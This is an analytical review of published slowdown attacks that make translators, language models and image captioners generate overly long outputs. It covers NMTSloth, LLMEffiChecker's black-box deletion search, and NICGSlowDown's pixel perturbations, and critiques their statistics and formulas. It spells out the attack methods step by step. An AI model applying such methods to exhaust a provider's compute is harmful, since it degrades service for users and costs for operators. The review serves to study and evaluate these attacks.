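The abstract reports that changing one character or token raised latency by "85% to 3153%". The average increases in CPU latency at ε = 1 look like this:

| Translator | Character edits | Token edits | Structure edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-NLP | 765% | 3,154% | 147% |
| AllenAI | 27% | 49% | 86% |
| T5 | 191% | 352% | 86% |

Across all nine combinations, the range is 27% to 3,154%. The lower end is about 85% only if we count just the most effective edit type for each translator: structure edits for AllenAI (86%) and token edits for T5 (352%) and H-NLP (3,154%). That fairly describes an attacker who can try all three types, but the abstract doesn't mention that it counts only the best one.

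The selection may not have been deliberate. The paper gives four such ranges, with lower ends of 85% for CPU latency, 86% for CPU energy, 76% for GPU latency and 68% for GPU energy. T5's structure edits, the weakest type on that model, scored close to these, at 85.7%, 86.9%, 75.8% and 68.8%. The best edits on AllenAI fit less well, at 86.1%, 84.2%, 69.6% and 68.8%. Chen and colleagues may have mistaken T5's lowest row for the lowest in the whole table and overlooked AllenAI.

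### Ordinary typing errors

Chen and colleagues stress that people often insert a wrong character when they type quickly, so a slowdown could happen by accident. SynError gives some idea of how often this would happen, because it makes typing errors without trying to lengthen the output. Its errors raised decoder calls by 19% on H-NLP, 2% on T5 and 0.4% on AllenAI, so a typical typing error evidently has very little effect.

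The 19% average increase on H-NLP could still come from a few extreme cases. Suppose one error in 200 makes a translation 40 times as long, as three token edits did on average, and the other 199 change nothing. The average increase would then be 39 / 200, or about 19.5%. The paper doesn't report how the increases were spread over sentences, so this is only one possibility. But if it were roughly right, an attacker who tried all 682 insertions for a single 10-letter word would find about three that caused such a runaway, even though ordinary users would rarely trigger one.

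The comparison with four other methods also doesn't show how much the gradient helps, because none of them tries to lengthen translations, and none does. A harder test would compare NMTSloth with a method that makes random edits, translates them all and keeps the longest output, as NMTSloth does with its own edits. Any advantage NMTSloth still had would then come from the gradient.

### The success ratio

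An average of 2,698% could come from a similar rise in every sentence or from enormous rises in some of them. The success ratio, written η, measures how many sentences the attack slows by more than normal variation would explain:

η = percentage of seed inputs for which Loops(x′) − Loops(x) ≥ λ × MSE

MSE is the mean squared error of the number of decoder calls among seed sentences with the same input length as x, and λ sets how strict the test is. This comparison makes sense because even sentences of equal length can have translations of different lengths.

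On H-NLP at λ = 5, character edits succeeded for 98% of seeds and token edits for 76%, while every comparison method succeeded for fewer than 5%. Token edits failed more often than character edits even though their average effect was much larger. This would make sense if token edits tend either to push a translation to the length cap or to have little effect. Across all of NMTSloth's settings, the average success ratio at λ = 3 was 68.9%.

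Chen and colleagues interpret λ = 3 with a statistical rule, which they state as 99.73% of inputs lying within three times the mean squared error (MSE). The rule concerns the standard deviation, which is the square root of the MSE when the errors are distances from the average. The two are not interchangeable in this test, because the left side of the inequality is measured in tokens and the MSE in tokens squared.

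If translations of equally long sentences have a standard deviation of 4 tokens, the MSE is 16. Three standard deviations are then 12 extra tokens, while three times the MSE is 48. With a standard deviation of half a token, the printed formula would set the lower threshold, 0.75 tokens instead of 1.5. Output lengths usually vary by more than one token, so the printed formula should make success harder to achieve, and the mistake doesn't undermine the attack's high scores.

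The researchers may well have computed it as printed. No H-NLP translation can gain more than 511 tokens, so an attack can succeed at λ = 5 only if the MSE is at most about 102. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 tokens, which is plausible for fairly short sentences.

The 99.73% figure also depends on a normal distribution, whereas output lengths can't fall below one token and sometimes run very long. In addition, it describes how far single values lie from their average, while the test compares two translations. The difference between two varying lengths varies more than either length does. The ratio is useful for ranking the methods, but a score at λ = 3 doesn't mean that only 0.27% of ordinary sentences would pass the same test.

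The scores at λ = 0 are even less informative. Any difference of zero or more passes the test, so a translation of unchanged length counts as a success. Some comparison methods scored 50% or higher on H-NLP in this way.

### Beam search and search time

NMTSloth's objective uses the single token chosen at each step, which matches greedy decoding better than beam search. Chen and colleagues tested the attack with the model keeping from one to five partial translations at a time. The attack worked slightly better with one, which is greedy decoding, and stayed fairly steady from two to five. Beam search therefore offers little protection, probably because the attack's final step tests each edit on the same decoder and selects one that works on it.

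Finding one edit (ε = 1) took an average of 17.0 seconds for characters, 16.2 for tokens and 18.8 for structure. Finding three (ε = 3) took 67.9, 75.0 and 57.7 seconds. Three edits therefore took up to 4.6 times as long as one, although the paper describes the growth as linear. A likely reason is that later rounds start from a sentence whose translation is already long, so each candidate takes longer to run.

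These times are short given the number of candidates. Character edits on H-NLP took 11.4 seconds per seed, but even a five-letter word has 6 × 62 = 372 possible insertions, which leaves about 31 milliseconds for each. The program probably translated many candidates in parallel on the GPU, or tested fewer than the formula gives.

In the German example, the victim lost about 20 seconds of CPU time, roughly as long as an average search for an edit takes. An attacker therefore gains little from sending that sentence once. The attack becomes worthwhile when the attacker can send the same edited sentence many times to a provider that doesn't cache translations.

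### The phone battery test

In the last experiment, Chen and colleagues ran T5 on a Samsung Galaxy S9+ with a 3,500 mAh battery. Translating the original 29-word sentence 300 times used less than 1% of the battery. Translating the edited version 300 times used 30%, or about 3.5 mAh per translation. This is the basis for the abstract's claim that attacked inputs drain more than 30 times as much battery power.

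The paper describes the edit as one inserted character, but the printed sentence adds both a bracket and a second "of", changing "the size of" to "the (size of of". Chen and colleagues' code repository has the same version.

A 30-fold drain is also hard to reconcile with T5's length cap. A full translation of 29 words needs at least roughly 29 tokens, so the edited sentence could produce at most about seven times as many tokens with a cap of 200, or about ten times as many with the public default of 300. In the main experiment, one character edit raised T5's CPU energy use by 194% on average, to about three times the normal amount.

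The gap could arise because T5 stopped early on the original sentence or because the phone version had a higher cap. Phones also tend to show a full battery for a while after charging, which would hide some of the original sentence's consumption. Chen and colleagues don't report the output lengths, and they tested only one sentence, so the factor of 30 may not hold for most other sentences or phones.

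## LLMEffiChecker: slowing translators without access to their gradients

NMTSloth needs a copy of the model because it computes gradients from the parameters. In LLMEffiChecker, Feng and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on NMTSloth, added a search that needs only the length of the model's outputs. They tested the gradient-based search and the new one on nine models: six translators, two models that complete sentences and one that writes code. The two searches did about equally well on the translators, so it is unclear how much the gradients had contributed.

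### Deleting one token at a time

The black-box search finds a critical token by experiment. It translates the original sentence and records the output length O. Then it deletes each input token in turn, translates what remains and records the new length Oᵢ. The critical token is the one with the largest

γᵢ = |Oᵢ − O|

Suppose that "The old clock stopped again" has five tokens and a translation of 7 tokens (all the lengths here are invented):

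| Deleted token | Output length | Change, γ |
|---|---|---|
| The | 6 | 1 |
| old | 6 | 1 |
| clock | 4 | 3 |
| stopped | 12 | 5 |
| again | 6 | 1 |

The search picks "stopped". Because γ ignores the sign of the change in length, a deletion that shortens the output counts as much as one that lengthens it by the same amount. If deleting "clock" had left a single output token, its γ would have been 6 and the search would have picked "clock", even though there would be no evidence that editing it would delay EOS.

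The search then edits the critical token, runs the model on every edited sentence and keeps the sentence with the longest output. Character and structure edits work as in NMTSloth. For token edits, the search replaces the critical token with random tokens from the vocabulary. Feng and colleagues expect an attacker to know roughly what the vocabulary contains, since models for the same task and language tend to have similar vocabularies.

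Finding the critical token in the example takes six queries, one for the whole sentence and five for the deletions. "Stopped" has seven letters, so any of 62 letters and digits can be inserted at eight positions, which gives 8 × 62 = 496 candidates. The total is 502 queries, nearly 99% of which test edits. A second edit requires another round of deletions and trials.

On the researchers' own machines, a black-box edit took an average of 10 seconds at the character level, 22 at the token level and 19 at the structure level. An attacker who has to send hundreds of requests to a commercial service would probably need longer, and would pay for each request.

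The search took longer on models whose outputs were harder to lengthen. Finding one token edit took 59 seconds on AllenAI's translator but 7 on H-NLP, although AllenAI's model is smaller and its outputs stayed shorter. This may be because the program stops trying candidates once one reaches the length cap, which would happen early on H-NLP and rarely on AllenAI's model.

### Results on nine models

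The three new translators are the University of Campinas's U-DL (English–Portuguese), Facebook's FairSeq (English–German) and MarianMT (English–Chinese). Flan-T5 and LaMini-GPT complete sentences, and CodeGen writes Python functions. These models are small, none much larger than a gigabyte.

The table shows I-Loops for a single token edit (ε = 1). The last column gives the largest increase for any one input in the black-box test.

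| Model | Listed cap | White-box average | Black-box average | Black-box maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-NLP | 512 | 2,698% | 2,557% | 10,140% |
| AllenAI | 200 | 25% | 71% | 1,233% |
| T5 | 200 | 307% | 319% | 1,817% |
| U-DL | 200 | 604% | 503% | 4,900% |
| FairSeq | 200 | 34% | 42% | 770% |
| MarianMT | 512 | 232% | 223% | 3,313% |
| Flan-T5 | 300 | 1,210% | 1,242% | 2,400% |
| LaMini-GPT | 200 | 369% | 242% | 525% |
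| CodeGen | 200 | 182% | 118% | 355% |

AllenAI and FairSeq resisted the attacks best, and Feng and colleagues don't explain why. The cap can't be the reason, because U-DL has the same cap and reached it easily. Size can't be the reason either, because AllenAI's model is the smallest of the six translators and FairSeq's is the largest. Both models translate English into German and have vocabularies of 42,024 tokens, and Feng and colleagues describe both as trained for the 2019 WMT competition. Something in that shared training may have made EOS harder to delay, but no experiment tests this.

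These models also resist the attack only on average. AllenAI's maximum increase of 1,233% would correspond to a translation growing from 15 tokens to 200, and FairSeq's 770% to one growing from 23 to 200. So one edit can apparently still push these models to the 200-token cap on some sentences.

The same arithmetic suggests that T5's real cap was lower than the listed 200. Its maxima of 1,817%, 945% and 785% correspond to translations of 6, 11 and 13 tokens that all grew to 115. A cap of 115 would leave T5's translations much less room to grow than the other translators' have, so its percentages probably understate how easily an edit can keep it from stopping. Flan-T5's maxima likewise fit a cap of 200 rather than 300.

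Allowing more edits didn't always slow the model more. On T5, black-box token edits raised decoder calls by 319% with one edit allowed (ε = 1) but only 258% with three (ε = 3). An attack that kept the best sentence found so far would never do worse with more edits to the same seed sentences. LLMEffiChecker may keep the best sentence from the latest round even when an earlier one produced a longer output, or the researchers may have used different seed sentences for each ε.

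The attacks also worked when the models sampled each token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most probable one. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being chosen. Feng and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and found the effect slightly stronger at 0.1.

### Does the gradient help?

NMTSloth uses the gradient twice, to choose which word to edit and, for token edits, to rank the possible replacements. For character and structure edits only the first use matters, so these two types give a fairly clean comparison of the gradient with deletion as ways of choosing the word. At ε = 1, average I-Loops were:

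| Translator | Character, white-box | Character, black-box | Structure, white-box | Structure, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-NLP | 564% | 908% | 142% | 200% |
| AllenAI | 35% | 32% | 66% | 66% |
| T5 | 169% | 232% | 78% | 252% |
| U-DL | 258% | 489% | 407% | 467% |
| FairSeq | 23% | 33% | 19% | 19% |
| MarianMT | 54% | 66% | 43% | 42% |

Deleting a word and measuring the change in output length worked as well as or better than using gradients in almost every case, and three times as well for structure edits on T5. Part of the reason may be that NMTSloth sums signed gradients, so large positive and negative values can cancel out. Deletion is cruder, but it directly measures the output length that the attacker wants to increase.

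For token edits, the black-box search uses random draws instead of the gradient ranking, and the scores hardly changed on most translators. This would be expected if the code uses the ranking formula as printed, because the formula's sign appears to be reversed.

The white-box attack's largest lead over the black-box attack on a translator, 604% against 503% on U-DL, is probably not real. Three different black-box settings on U-DL scored exactly 502.85%, which suggests that every translation had reached the cap of 200 tokens. If so, the original translations averaged 33 tokens. White-box token edits levelled off at 642.38%, which would mean the originals averaged 27 tokens. The two attacks therefore seem to have run on different seed sentences, and the black-box attack could not have scored higher on its own set.

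Different seeds could also shift the other comparisons, so small gaps mean little. Latency is even harder to compare. The white-box averages for H-NLP, AllenAI and T5, including the GPU times, are identical to those in the NMTSloth paper, although Feng and colleagues name a newer GPU. They probably reused the old white-box measurements and timed only the black-box attack on the new machine.

Feng and colleagues argue that random mutation often fails because there are too many possible edits. But they reuse the four comparison methods from the NMTSloth experiment and don't test random edits selected for output length, so we can't tell how much even the deletion step contributes.

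### The ablation study

Feng and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes part of a method to see how much it contributes. They removed one of the two terms in the quantity that the white-box search is designed to lower. The full version adds the probability of EOS to the probability of each chosen token, and the reduced version keeps only the EOS probability. Both versions still use gradients and run every candidate at the end, so the study doesn't directly measure what the gradient adds.

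The reduced version did worse in 20 of 27 comparisons (nine models with three edit types each), and the rise in decoder calls shrank by 18% on average. Some of the changes were much larger:

| Model and edit type (ε = 1) | Full white-box | EOS term only | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-NLP, token | 2,698% | 1,595% | 2,557% |
| LaMini-GPT, character | 323% | 132% | 141% |
| LaMini-GPT, structure | 347% | 104% | 192% |
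| AllenAI, character | 35% | 45% | 32% |

The gradient evidently influences the search, because changing the formula changes the result, but it can also mislead it. On H-NLP, tokens chosen to lower the probability of EOS did worse than random tokens at a word chosen by deletion. The formula's second term made up for this, but on AllenAI, dropping that term improved all three edit types.

Gradients helped most clearly on LaMini-GPT, where the full white-box attack beat the black-box one for every edit type, but this advantage vanished without the second term. For translators, the evidence suggests that most of the attack's effect comes from trying many edits and keeping the one that produces the longest output. A provider therefore gains little protection from keeping its model's parameters secret if it lets users send unlimited queries.

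### Sentence completion and code

The completion test used 1,000 unfinished passages from HellaSwag, a dataset of everyday situations that a model has to continue. The scores are high, but a long output is weaker evidence of a fault here than in translation, where the output should end once it has covered the source sentence. A story about a woman eating in a restaurant can reasonably go on for some time.

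Edits that were not chosen to lengthen the output also lengthened completions more than translations. On LaMini-GPT, synthetic typing errors raised I-Loops by 88%, and SIT's word substitutions raised it by 154%. None of the four comparison methods raised it by more than 20% on any translator. The black-box score of 242% for token edits on LaMini-GPT is therefore less impressive than the same score would be on a translator.

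For CodeGen, Feng and colleagues used 427 short Python problems and ended generation at EOS or any of several other strings, such as a new line that starts with "def" or "class". A slowdown edit has to keep the model from producing any of these, which may help explain CodeGen's lower scores.

I-Loops probably means something different for LaMini-GPT and CodeGen than for the other models. Both are decoder-only models, which treat the input and output as one continuous text. Feng and colleagues mention that such models return the prompt as part of their output. If the researchers measured the length of that combined text, the percentages understate the increase in generated text. Suppose a 30-token prompt normally gets a 10-token continuation, and an edit makes the combined text reach a 200-token cap. The combined text grows from 40 to 200 tokens, an increase of 400%, but the generated part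 grows from 10 to 170, an increase of 1,600%.

The latency figures support this explanation. White-box token edits raised LaMini-GPT's decoder calls by a reported 369% but its CPU latency by 2,539%. For CodeGen, the reported increases were 182% in decoder calls and 578% in CPU latency.

The gap disappears in a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for which Feng and colleagues took the number of generated tokens from the service's responses. On 500 HellaSwag passages, one black-box token edit raised the number of tokens by 177% and latency by 157%. Structure edits raised the number of tokens by 91% and character edits by 26%, while the comparison methods changed it by −1% to 7%. GPT-3.5 was completing passages here too, so the test doesn't show how it would behave as a translator.

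### Conflicting headline numbers

In the published version, Feng and colleagues give several ranges for the rise in latency:

| Place in the paper | Range |
|---|---|
| Abstract | 325% to 3,244% |
| Introduction, CPU | 322% to 3,154% |
| List of contributions | 291% to 12,536% |

In the results section, the preprint gives a further range of 100% to 776% for CPU latency on the six translators.

The differences come partly from mixing averages with maxima. The introduction's 3,154% is the average for white-box token edits on H-NLP. No average in the paper comes near 12,536%, so it must come from a single extreme input, although it doesn't appear in the table of maxima. The range of 100% to 776% must be averaged over several translators, because on FairSeq alone a single edit never raised average CPU latency by more than 33%.

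None of the lower ends of the reported ranges reflect the resistant models. The abstract implies that one edit at least quadruples the response time, which is untrue of AllenAI and FairSeq. A survey by Gu and colleagues repeats the abstract's range without noting these exceptions.

The 936% rise in CPU latency reported for two black-box character edits on AllenAI is almost certainly an error, because the same edits raised decoder calls by only 84%, GPU latency by 98% and CPU energy by 132%. For one edit on the same model, the listed average rise in CPU latency (226%) is higher than the listed maximum (185%), which is impossible for the same set of measurements. Something other than translation may have delayed the CPU during one of the runs, or someone may have copied the numbers wrongly.

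### Tests on general language models

Many people now translate with general language models instead of dedicated translation systems. *LLMEffiChecker* does not test this use, and later work comes close but does not fully cover it. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) says NMTSloth's strategy can be extended to any language model with a decoder, but this claim is not an experimental result.

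Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran LLMEffiChecker on larger models as a comparison for their own attack in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others were also trained to follow instructions. The table gives average output lengths in tokens. The cap was 1,024 tokens for every model except LLaMA-30B, which had a cap of 2,048.

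| Model | Type | Normal inputs | LLMEffiChecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | Base | 622 | 1,053 |
| LLaMA-7B | Base | 611 | 682 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Base | 819 | 834 |
| StableLM | Fine-tuned | 388 | 688 |
| Alpaca | Fine-tuned | 179 | 193 |
| Koala | Fine-tuned | 358 | 325 |
| Vicuna | Fine-tuned | 313 | 273 |
| Orca | Fine-tuned | 286 | 203 |
| ChatGLM | Fine-tuned | 263 | 182 |
| Samantha | Fine-tuned | 232 | 150 |

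Five of the seven fine-tuned models produced shorter outputs for the attacked inputs than for normal ones. But the normal inputs were a separate collection of prompts, so the table doesn't compare each sentence with its own edited version. The attacked prompts may have needed shorter answers. Dong and colleagues also averaged the results for the three edit types, which would hide a strong result for token edits.

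They suggest the results are weak because newer models tolerate typing errors better and because these models split unfamiliar words into known pieces instead of marking them as unknown. The second reason isn't convincing, because T5 also splits words into pieces and one edit still lengthened its translations. The first is more plausible, though tolerance of typing errors should matter less for token edits, which replace a whole word.

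Dong and colleagues go further and describe the earlier attacks as effective only on models with a separate encoder. The results on LaMini-GPT and GPT-3.5 contradict that, at least for sentence completion. Dong and colleagues' own attack also shows that larger decoder-only models can be made to generate for too long. It lowers the probability of EOS at every position, and on the LLaMA models between 84% and 100% of outputs reached the length cap. But it creates a 32-token prompt from scratch, usually an incoherent one, so its results are weak evidence about small edits to a sentence someone wants translated.

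In their September 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues discuss no translation-model test newer than LLMEffiChecker's. They suggest that an attacker could hide slowdown edits in invisible Unicode characters, but cite no experiment that tried it. The published evidence on translation therefore comes mainly from small, dedicated models, and it is unclear how a current general model would respond to a one-word edit in a text it is translating. Better training may make runaway translations rarer, but a higher cap would let each one use more compute. A 20-token translation can grow about 26-fold under H-NLP's cap of 512, and about 205-fold under the cap of 4,096 that Dong and colleagues used in one test.

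## NICGSlowDown: image changes that lengthen captions

NICGSlowDown makes a captioning model write for too long by making small, hard-to-see changes to an image's pixels. Chen and colleagues tested it on four models, which then produced two to six times as many tokens as before, and the captions became almost useless.

A caption has no single correct length. In MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs that researchers use for training, one person described a picture of a race as "trucks racing" and another used 16 words. A model that learns from both captions doesn't learn a firm rule for when to stop.

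### Why pixels are easier to search than words

Replacing a word is too large a change for a gradient to predict its effect well, and the attacks on translators seem to depend mainly on trying many edits. A pixel value can move from 0.500 to 0.501, and the gradient is reliable for a step that small. NICGSlowDown therefore takes up to 1,000 small steps per image, recomputing the gradient each time, and doesn't need to compare candidate edits.

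As in translation, the number of decoder calls has no useful gradient, so at each step the attack runs the captioner, treats the resulting caption as fixed and computes how the pixels affect the token scores that produced it. After enough steps, a different token scores highest at some position, and the attack continues from the new caption.

Chen and colleagues replace the number of decoder calls with two losses that the attack tries to lower. A penalty discourages the image change δ from exceeding the size limit ε, and a change of variables keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

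### Keeping every pixel valid

The attack adjusts a new variable w instead of the pixel values themselves. Each value of the attacked image is

x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so x′ stays between 0 and 1 for any w. The search starts from w = arctanh(2x − 1), which gives the original image.

A pixel with value 0.8 starts at w = 0.693. Raising w by 0.1 changes the pixel to 0.830. Raising w by 5 changes the pixel to 0.99999, and no increase in w can take it past 1.

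As a side effect, very dark and very bright pixels change slowly. A pixel value x′ changes at a rate of 2x′(1 − x′) per unit of w, which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only 0.02 for a value of 0.01. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite w, so a program must first move them slightly inside the range.

### Lowering the score of EOS

Before it chooses a token, the decoder gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit, written l. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

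p(j) = exp(l(j)) / Σ exp(l(k)), summed over all tokens k

The first loss compares the logit of the end-of-sequence token (EOS) with the average logit, weighted by probability:

L_eos = (1/n) × Σ (lᵢ(EOS) − Σₖ pᵢ(k) × lᵢ(k)), summed over steps i = 1 to n

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "dog", "runs" and EOS, with logits of 0, 1 and 2 at some step. Their probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the average logit is 1.58 and the loss is 2 − 1.58 = 0.42. With the probabilities held fixed, the gradient is 1 − p(EOS) for the EOS logit and −p for each of the others. Going down the gradient therefore lowers EOS and raises the other two. Two steps of size 1 give:

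| | Logits: dog, runs, EOS | Probabilities: dog, runs, EOS | L_eos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.00, 1.00, 2.00 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.42 |
| After one step | 0.09, 1.24, 1.67 | 0.11, 0.35, 0.54 | 0.32 |
| After two steps | 0.20, 1.60, 1.20 | 0.13, 0.52, 0.35 | −0.08 |

"Runs" now has a higher logit than EOS, so the caption continues. A real attack can only change the pixels, not the logits directly, and those changes affect every logit at every step of the caption.

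### What the lemma establishes

A more obvious loss would be the average of log p(EOS). Chen and colleagues present L_eos as a substitute that takes less computation, and they state in a lemma that it converges to the obvious loss. Their proof shows only that the two losses have the same gradient. Their values differ; at the start of the example, L_eos is 0.42 and log p(EOS) is −0.41. The gap of 0.83 is the entropy of the three probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

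Equal gradients are all that the attack needs. But the proof holds the weights pᵢ(k) fixed, although they also change with the image. A program that differentiates the whole formula, weights included, gets a different gradient that can point the wrong way. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, the loss at one step is

(1 − p) × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of EOS. This equals 0 at p = 50%, peaks at 0.28 near 78% and is back down to 0.21 at 91%. Starting from 91%, the attack could lower the loss by making EOS even more likely. In the paper's own example, the caption "A dog runs in snow", EOS has a probability of 91% at the last step.

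The saving in computation is probably small too. The decoder has to compute every logit anyway to choose its next token, and the vocabularies have only 2,633 and 11,569 tokens.

The published results may not depend on this formula. *NICGSlowDown [CVPR22]*, a set of anonymous notes in Chinese by someone who reran part of the experiment, quotes code that uses a different loss. For each step, the code computes −ln(1 − s), where s is the probability of EOS plus the probability of the chosen token, or just the probability of EOS if that is the chosen token. Lowering this loss always lowers s, which is nearly the same sum NMTSloth uses for translation. The notes are a weak source and explain some of the losses incorrectly, but the code they quote is specific.

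### Changing the earlier words

Lowering the score of EOS may not be enough if the words before it stay the same. In the paper's example, the decoder chooses these tokens:

| Step | Chosen token | Its probability | Probability of EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 2 | dog | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 3 | runs | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 4 | in | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 5 | snow | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 6 | EOS | 0.91 | 0.91 |

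After "A dog runs in snow", an ending is by far the most natural continuation. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which lowers the score of whichever token oᵢ the model chose:

L_dep = (1/n) × Σ (lᵢ(oᵢ) − Σₖ pᵢ(k) × lᵢ(k))

"Runs" is the least certain choice and so probably the easiest to replace. If another word takes its place, the decoder recomputes everything that follows, and the sentence may no longer be complete at the sixth step. The two losses combine as

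L_deg = L_eos + λ × L_dep

where λ sets the weight of the second one.

The two losses can conflict. Lowering the score of "snow" shifts probability to every other token, including EOS, which could end the caption a word early. At a step like this, the gradient for the EOS logit is 1 − (1 + λ) × p(EOS), and the attack lowers the logit only if this gradient is positive. With λ = 1, the gradient is 0.82. With λ = 10,000, the value printed in the paper, it would be about −899, and the attack would raise the EOS logit.

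That value almost certainly belongs to a different weight. Chen and colleagues also use λ for the penalty on perturbation size, and they say they tested values of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. But they label the columns of their results 10, 100 and 1,000, and the column for 100 matches the main results exactly. The code in *NICGSlowDown [CVPR22]* also multiplies the penalty by 100, so they probably used 100.

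The choice of setting made little difference. On one model, I-Loop (the percentage increase in decoder calls) was 483.86% at all three settings, which is consistent with the captions having reached the cap. But no experiment tests the attack without L_dep, so L_dep's contribution to the attack on captions is unknown.

### The penalty and the update loop

The penalty is zero while the change stays within the limit and grows steadily beyond it:

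L_per = 0 if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, otherwise ‖δ‖ − ε

The attack then repeats five steps:

1. Compute the image x′ from w.
2. Run the captioner on x′ and compute L_deg.
3. Measure δ = x′ − x and compute the penalty.
4. Add the weighted penalty to L_deg and compute the gradient of the total with respect to w.
5. Move w a small distance and start again.

The paper prints the last step as

w = w + lr × ∇

where ∇ is the gradient and lr the step size. A gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises, so adding it would make EOS more likely and push the image further past the limit. In the three-token example, one step with this sign raises the probability of EOS from 67% to 77%. The step should subtract the gradient, since Chen and colleagues describe the attack as minimising the loss.

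NMTSloth's formula for ranking tokens has a similar sign problem, but NMTSloth also tests its candidates on the model, which could hide a mistake. NICGSlowDown has no such test, so if its code had increased the loss, the captions should have become shorter. They became longer, which is good evidence that the error is only in the printed algorithm. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack and prints the corresponding step with a minus sign.

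### Four captioners and six comparison methods

Chen and colleagues trained two captioners on Flickr8k, using 6,000 images, and two on MS-COCO, using 82,783. Each combines an image network with a recurrent decoder that uses attention:

| Dataset | Image encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | ResNeXt | LSTM |
| Flickr8k | GoogLeNet | RNN |
| MS-COCO | MobileNets | LSTM |
| MS-COCO | ResNet | RNN |

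An RNN is a basic recurrent network, and an LSTM is a variant that retains information for longer. The charts in the paper's appendix and the names in the code both pair MobileNet with an RNN and ResNet with an LSTM, so the paper may have swapped the last two decoders.

The length cap was 60 tokens, and each attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations. The researchers compared NICGSlowDown with six other ways of changing an image, none of them designed to lengthen captions. Two, PGD and CW, are accuracy attacks. The other four are distortions: Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, quantisation (reducing the number of brightness levels) and a method labelled TVM, which smooths the image.

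### How much longer the captions became

The table lists results from the largest increase in decoder calls to the smallest. The fourth column gives the highest score among the six comparison methods, and the last column gives the fall in BLEU score.

| Image encoder | Norm | I-Loop | Best comparison method | Fall in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | L2 | 484% | 87% | 100% |
| GoogLeNet | L2 | 481% | 19% | 99% |
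| MobileNets | L2 | 434% | 48% | 99% |
| ResNet | L2 | 409% | 19% | 91% |
| MobileNets | L-infinity | 380% | 63% | 91% |
| ResNeXt | L-infinity | 354% | 45% | 93% |
| GoogLeNet | L-infinity | 271% | 37% | 91% |
| ResNet | L-infinity | 115% | 74% | 69% |

NICGSlowDown beat every comparison method in all eight settings, although its lead was small in the last one. The accuracy attacks also lengthened some captions. PGD nearly doubled the number of decoder calls on the ResNeXt model, and CW raised it by 74% on the ResNet model. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy attacks do not affect efficiency is therefore too strong.

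Latency rose less than the number of decoder calls. On the MobileNets captioner, the average increases were:

| Norm | Decoder calls | CPU latency | GPU latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 434% | 156% | 297% |
| L-infinity | 380% | 91% | 211% |

The GPU figure is higher than the CPU figure on every model, probably because a GPU speeds up the image encoder more than the decoder, which generates one token at a time. Decoding then takes a larger share of the total time, so longer captions have a larger relative effect.

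The largest rise in latency in the main results was 297%, as shown in the table above. The abstract states that latency rose by up to 483.86%, but that number is the increase in decoder calls.

JPEG compression, one of the comparison methods, offers a rough check on the timings. It doesn't depend on the choice of norm, and its decoder-call scores are identical under both, so the researchers apparently timed the same images twice. On the MobileNets model, GPU latency rose by 2% in one set of measurements and 20% in the other. On the ResNeXt model, CPU latency fell by 3% in one and 15% in the other. The code in *NICGSlowDown [CVPR22]* times each image five times on the GPU but only once on the CPU, which may add to the noise.

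Noise of this size is far too small to explain most of NICGSlowDown's effects. The exceptions are two increases in CPU time under L-infinity attacks, 8% on the GoogLeNet model and 21% on the ResNet model. These increases are weak evidence of a slowdown, even though the captions clearly became longer.

### How much the images changed

The methods changed the images by very different amounts. These are averages over the four models:

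| Method | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| NICGSlowDown | 4.64 | 0.04 |
| PGD | 39.98 | 0.03 |
| CW | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian noise | 38.16 | 0.03 |
| TVM | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Quantisation | 160.99 | 0.98 |
| JPEG | 160.96 | 0.93 |

NICGSlowDown's average L-infinity change is 0.04, above the limit of 0.03, so the changes to many images must have exceeded it. This can happen because the attack only penalizes large changes, and a longer caption can outweigh the penalty. PGD stays at 0.03 because it cuts any larger change back to the limit after each step.

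The overshoot probably isn't why the attack worked. When Gao and colleagues reran NICGSlowDown on a newer captioner, BLIP, with a hard limit of 8 brightness levels (about 0.03), the average caption still grew from 10 tokens to 179.

Another possible cause is in the quoted code, which for L-infinity uses the largest change's position in the list of pixel values instead of its size. A position has no gradient, so the penalty couldn't have restrained the attack. But without a working penalty, the L-infinity attack should have lengthened captions at least as much as the L2 attack, and it lengthened them less. The researchers may have used a different version of that line for the published results.

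For L2, the code appears to compare the squared distance with the limit of 40, which would make the real limit √40, or about 6.3. This would explain why NICGSlowDown's average distances on the four models were only between 4.25 and 5.18. PGD used almost the full distance of 40. NICGSlowDown therefore outperformed it with about a ninth of the L2 change, which makes that comparison more convincing.

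The other comparisons are less informative. CW's L2 changes were about a hundredth the size of NICGSlowDown's, so their small effect is unsurprising. The JPEG and quantisation figures look wrong. In a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the size the code uses, replacing evenly spread brightness values with plain grey gives an L2 distance of 128. JPEG compression should change a picture far less than that, yet the reported distance is 161. The rerun in *NICGSlowDown [CVPR22]* gave about 163, so the cause is probably in the code rather than a typo in the paper.

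The results for Gaussian noise are the clearest evidence that the gradient matters. The noise changed images about eight times as much as NICGSlowDown did, measured by L2 distance, but raised decoder calls by at most 8%. A single random change to the pixels evidently does very little, but Chen and colleagues didn't try generating many noisy copies of an image and keeping the one with the longest caption, which would be the equivalent of the black-box search on translators.

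### A hidden change with a visible result

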